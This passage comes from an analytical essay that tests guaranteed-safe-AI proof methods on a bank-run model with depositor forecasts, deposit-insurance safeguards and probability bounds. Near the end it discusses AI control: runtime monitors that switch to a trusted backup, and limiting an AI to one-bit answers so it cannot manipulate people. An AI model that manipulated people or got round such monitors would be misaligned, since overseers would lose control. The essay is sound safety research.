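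Allowing more beliefs, rules, signals or shocks, or a longer horizon, can add states to the set of reachable states but never removes any. A safety proof for a larger set therefore covers every smaller set inside it, so a model can exaggerate what people might do and still be sound. But the exaggeration may make the proof fail for a system that is actually safe, as with the outer bounds for repeated games.

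### The bank with a 20% limit

At the bank, fewer than 20% of depositors withdraw only if the forecast is below about 28.7%. If depositors' first forecast is below that level, they expect each outcome to recur, and they receive no news or shocks, then withdrawals start under 20% and keep falling, so the requirement always holds. The proof is correct, but it depends on each of these assumptions.

If depositors initially expect between 28.7% and 50% to withdraw, withdrawals also settle at the safe equilibrium, but they exceed the 20% limit on the way. Starting from an expectation of 40%, withdrawals stay above the limit for two rounds if depositors expect each outcome to recur, and for eight rounds if they average past outcomes, counting the initial 40% as one observation. Both cases would count as safe under a proof that covers only the end point, even though a bank with only enough cash for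 20% of its depositors would fail in the first round.

Under some learning rules, withdrawals can exceed the limit even when earlier withdrawals stayed below it. Suppose a shock raises withdrawals from 5% to 19%. If depositors extrapolate, much as people did in the laboratory markets, they expect another 14-point rise and forecast 33%. About 25% of them then withdraw, which is above the limit.

A public signal can have the same effect without any earlier rise. Suppose depositors expect 10% to withdraw and then hear a rumour that 60% will. If more than 28% of them believe it, withdrawals exceed the limit in that round. If more than 76% believe it, over half withdraw. A full run follows if everyone then expects the last outcome to recur.

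Small shocks can also accumulate. Suppose depositors revise their forecasts by a fixed fraction of each forecast error, as in the model of escapes, and misjudge withdrawals by at most 9.6 percentage points. If their forecasts start below 21%, they stay there, because at 21% the pull back toward zero is at least as strong as the push from the largest misjudgment. Withdrawals then never exceed about 11.5%. If depositors can misjudge withdrawals by 10 points, enough consecutive misjudgments in the same direction lead to a full bank run. Normally distributed misjudgments have no upper limit, so an escape is always possible.

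### Adding a safeguard

Now suppose a share c of depositors never withdraw, perhaps because they have full deposit insurance, while the others respond as before. The response becomes (1 − c)R(p). Apart from p = 0, a fixed point has to satisfy

(1 − c)(3p − 2p²) = 1.

The expression 3p − 2p² is never more than 9/8, which it reaches at p = 3/4. The bad fixed points therefore vanish once c exceeds 1/9. With c = 0.2, we can also show how quickly withdrawals fall, because

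0.9p − 0.8R(p) = 0.1p(4p − 3)².

The right-hand side is never negative, so withdrawals are at least a tenth below the forecast. If depositors expect each round's withdrawals to repeat in the next, withdrawals shrink by at least a tenth each round from any starting point. In control theory, a quantity that must keep falling in this way is called a Lyapunov function. Ammann values such certificates because they are much easier to check than to find, so an AI can search for one and a small trusted program can check it. Here the check takes one line of algebra and doesn't require a list of equilibria.

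This proves that the bank ends up safe, but not that withdrawals always stay within the 20% limit. If depositors first expect a full run and then expect each round's withdrawals to match the previous round's, withdrawals are 80%, 72%, 64%, 57%, 48%, 38%, 26% and then 13%, so they exceed the limit for seven rounds. If depositors instead expect the average of past outcomes, counting the initial 100% as one observation, withdrawals exceed the limit for more than 1,000 rounds.

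To keep withdrawals under 20% in every round, we need an upper limit on what depositors might forecast. If nobody's forecast ever exceeds P, withdrawals never exceed (1 − c)R(P), because R never decreases. This holds for any learning rule, signal or horizon that keeps forecasts at or below P.

| Highest forecast anyone might hold, P | Share who never withdraw, c, must exceed |
|---|---|
| 28% | No safeguard needed |
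| 30% | 7% |
| 40% | 43% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 69% |
| 100% | 80% |

The last row holds whatever depositors believe, because if more than 80% of them never withdraw, fewer than 20% can. Removing the bad equilibria takes a much smaller safeguard than guaranteeing the limit on every path, just over 11%.

The proof for c = 0.2 works for any response R that never exceeds 1.125 times the forecast before the safeguard applies, so it does not need the exact formula for R. But if R were more than about 11% stronger than assumed, bad equilibria could return.

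The proof also assumes that only the forecast causes withdrawals. If bad news adds 8 percentage points to withdrawals in every round, a bad equilibrium returns at about 78%. For the proof to hold, the other depositors must also respond as they did before the safeguard. If they took the new insurance as a sign that the bank was in trouble, R would rise.

### Is this too much to ask?

The requirement covers only reachable states, so a system can meet it without being safe in every conceivable situation, which engineers might object is impossible. Hatfield-Dodds would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why than build a full world model, but the proof sometimes needs only simple algebra, as in the bank example. If a proof would take too much work, the designer can use the definition to find assumptions that would make it easier. For example, ruling out forecasts above 40% reduces the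 necessary safeguard from 80% of depositors to 43%. The designer then has to defend that assumption, and threat modelling can help.

Safety is also easier to prove over a shorter period. Ammann describes a design where a capable controller runs the system only while a simpler backup could still return it to safety. The verifier checks a few steps ahead and switches to the backup before the system leaves the recoverable region. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, monitoring systems while they run is the most mature way to check AI agents' plans, but its guarantees cover only one step or a short period.

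Looking two steps ahead works well when the state changes gradually. But beliefs can change suddenly, as when a public announcement moves depositors' beliefs from 10% to 60% in a single step. Looking ahead then helps only if the verification covers the possible announcements, or if the backup works from any state.

### Would a bound on the probability be enough?

A specification may also allow a small risk. Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the proposal does not depend on a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, the bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000.

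This is reasonable for shocks whose odds we can measure, but we have no comparable odds for people's choice of equilibrium. If a bank has gone 300 rounds without a run, we can be 95% confident that the risk per round is below 1%, if the risk is constant and the rounds are independent. But a rumour or a run at a similar bank may suddenly change the risk.

Public signals also undermine calculations that multiply small risks together. If two banks each have a 1% chance of a run and the runs are independent, the probability that both have one is 1 in 10,000. If the same signal triggers both runs, the probability is 1 in 100.

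A better approach uses probabilities for measurable shocks and the worst case for beliefs and signals. For example, a regulator could require that the chance of exceeding the limit within 100 rounds is below 1% for every starting forecast up to 40%. The formal definition of guaranteed safe AI allows this because its world model can return a set of distributions instead of one.

### Leaving out what people cannot learn

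Learnability can rule out some end points, such as the equilibrium at 1/2, but withdrawals may still pass near that level. If depositors start at 49% and expect each outcome to recur, withdrawals end at zero but exceed 20% for the first eight rounds.

The run at p = 1 is learnable, so this argument cannot rule it out. Learnability also depends on how people forecast, as statistical sunspots show. A proof that relies on learnability has to state which learning rules it allows, and those rules should be based on evidence of how people actually forecast.

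### When nobody knows the response function

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows R. The proof for c = 0.2 needs only an upper bound on R, but even that may be difficult to establish. In calm periods, forecasts of up to 10% lead to withdrawals of less than 3%, which reveals almost nothing about R near 75%, where the bound matters most. Testing the response there would mean publishing a forecast that could start a run. Laboratory experiments are safer, but the behavior of groups of ten did not predict the behavior of groups of eighty.

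AI can help write models, but the models still need checking. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports that 134 of 135 AI-written game models passed a mechanical audit, but only 28 exactly matched the reference. An invented or missing option changes which states are reachable in the model, and even a perfect verifier cannot correct that error.

In the comments on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, readers asked how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology. One answer was to assume that people are safe from manipulation if the AI can send them only a limited number of bits. Ammann had proposed that an AI should either give a solution proved to be the only correct one or decline to answer, which would limit it to one bit. This could make it much harder to manipulate an individual, but one public bit, such as the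 earlier rain forecast, is enough to coordinate a crowd.

Since the model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system and switching to a trusted backup when observations contradict the model. The bank could suspend payments if withdrawals rose faster than R allows. But depositors would see the switch, so the proof must also cover their reaction to it. In Diamond's model, a credible suspension remains safe when that reaction is included. If the bank instead announced an error in its model without such protection, the announcement might itself cause a run.
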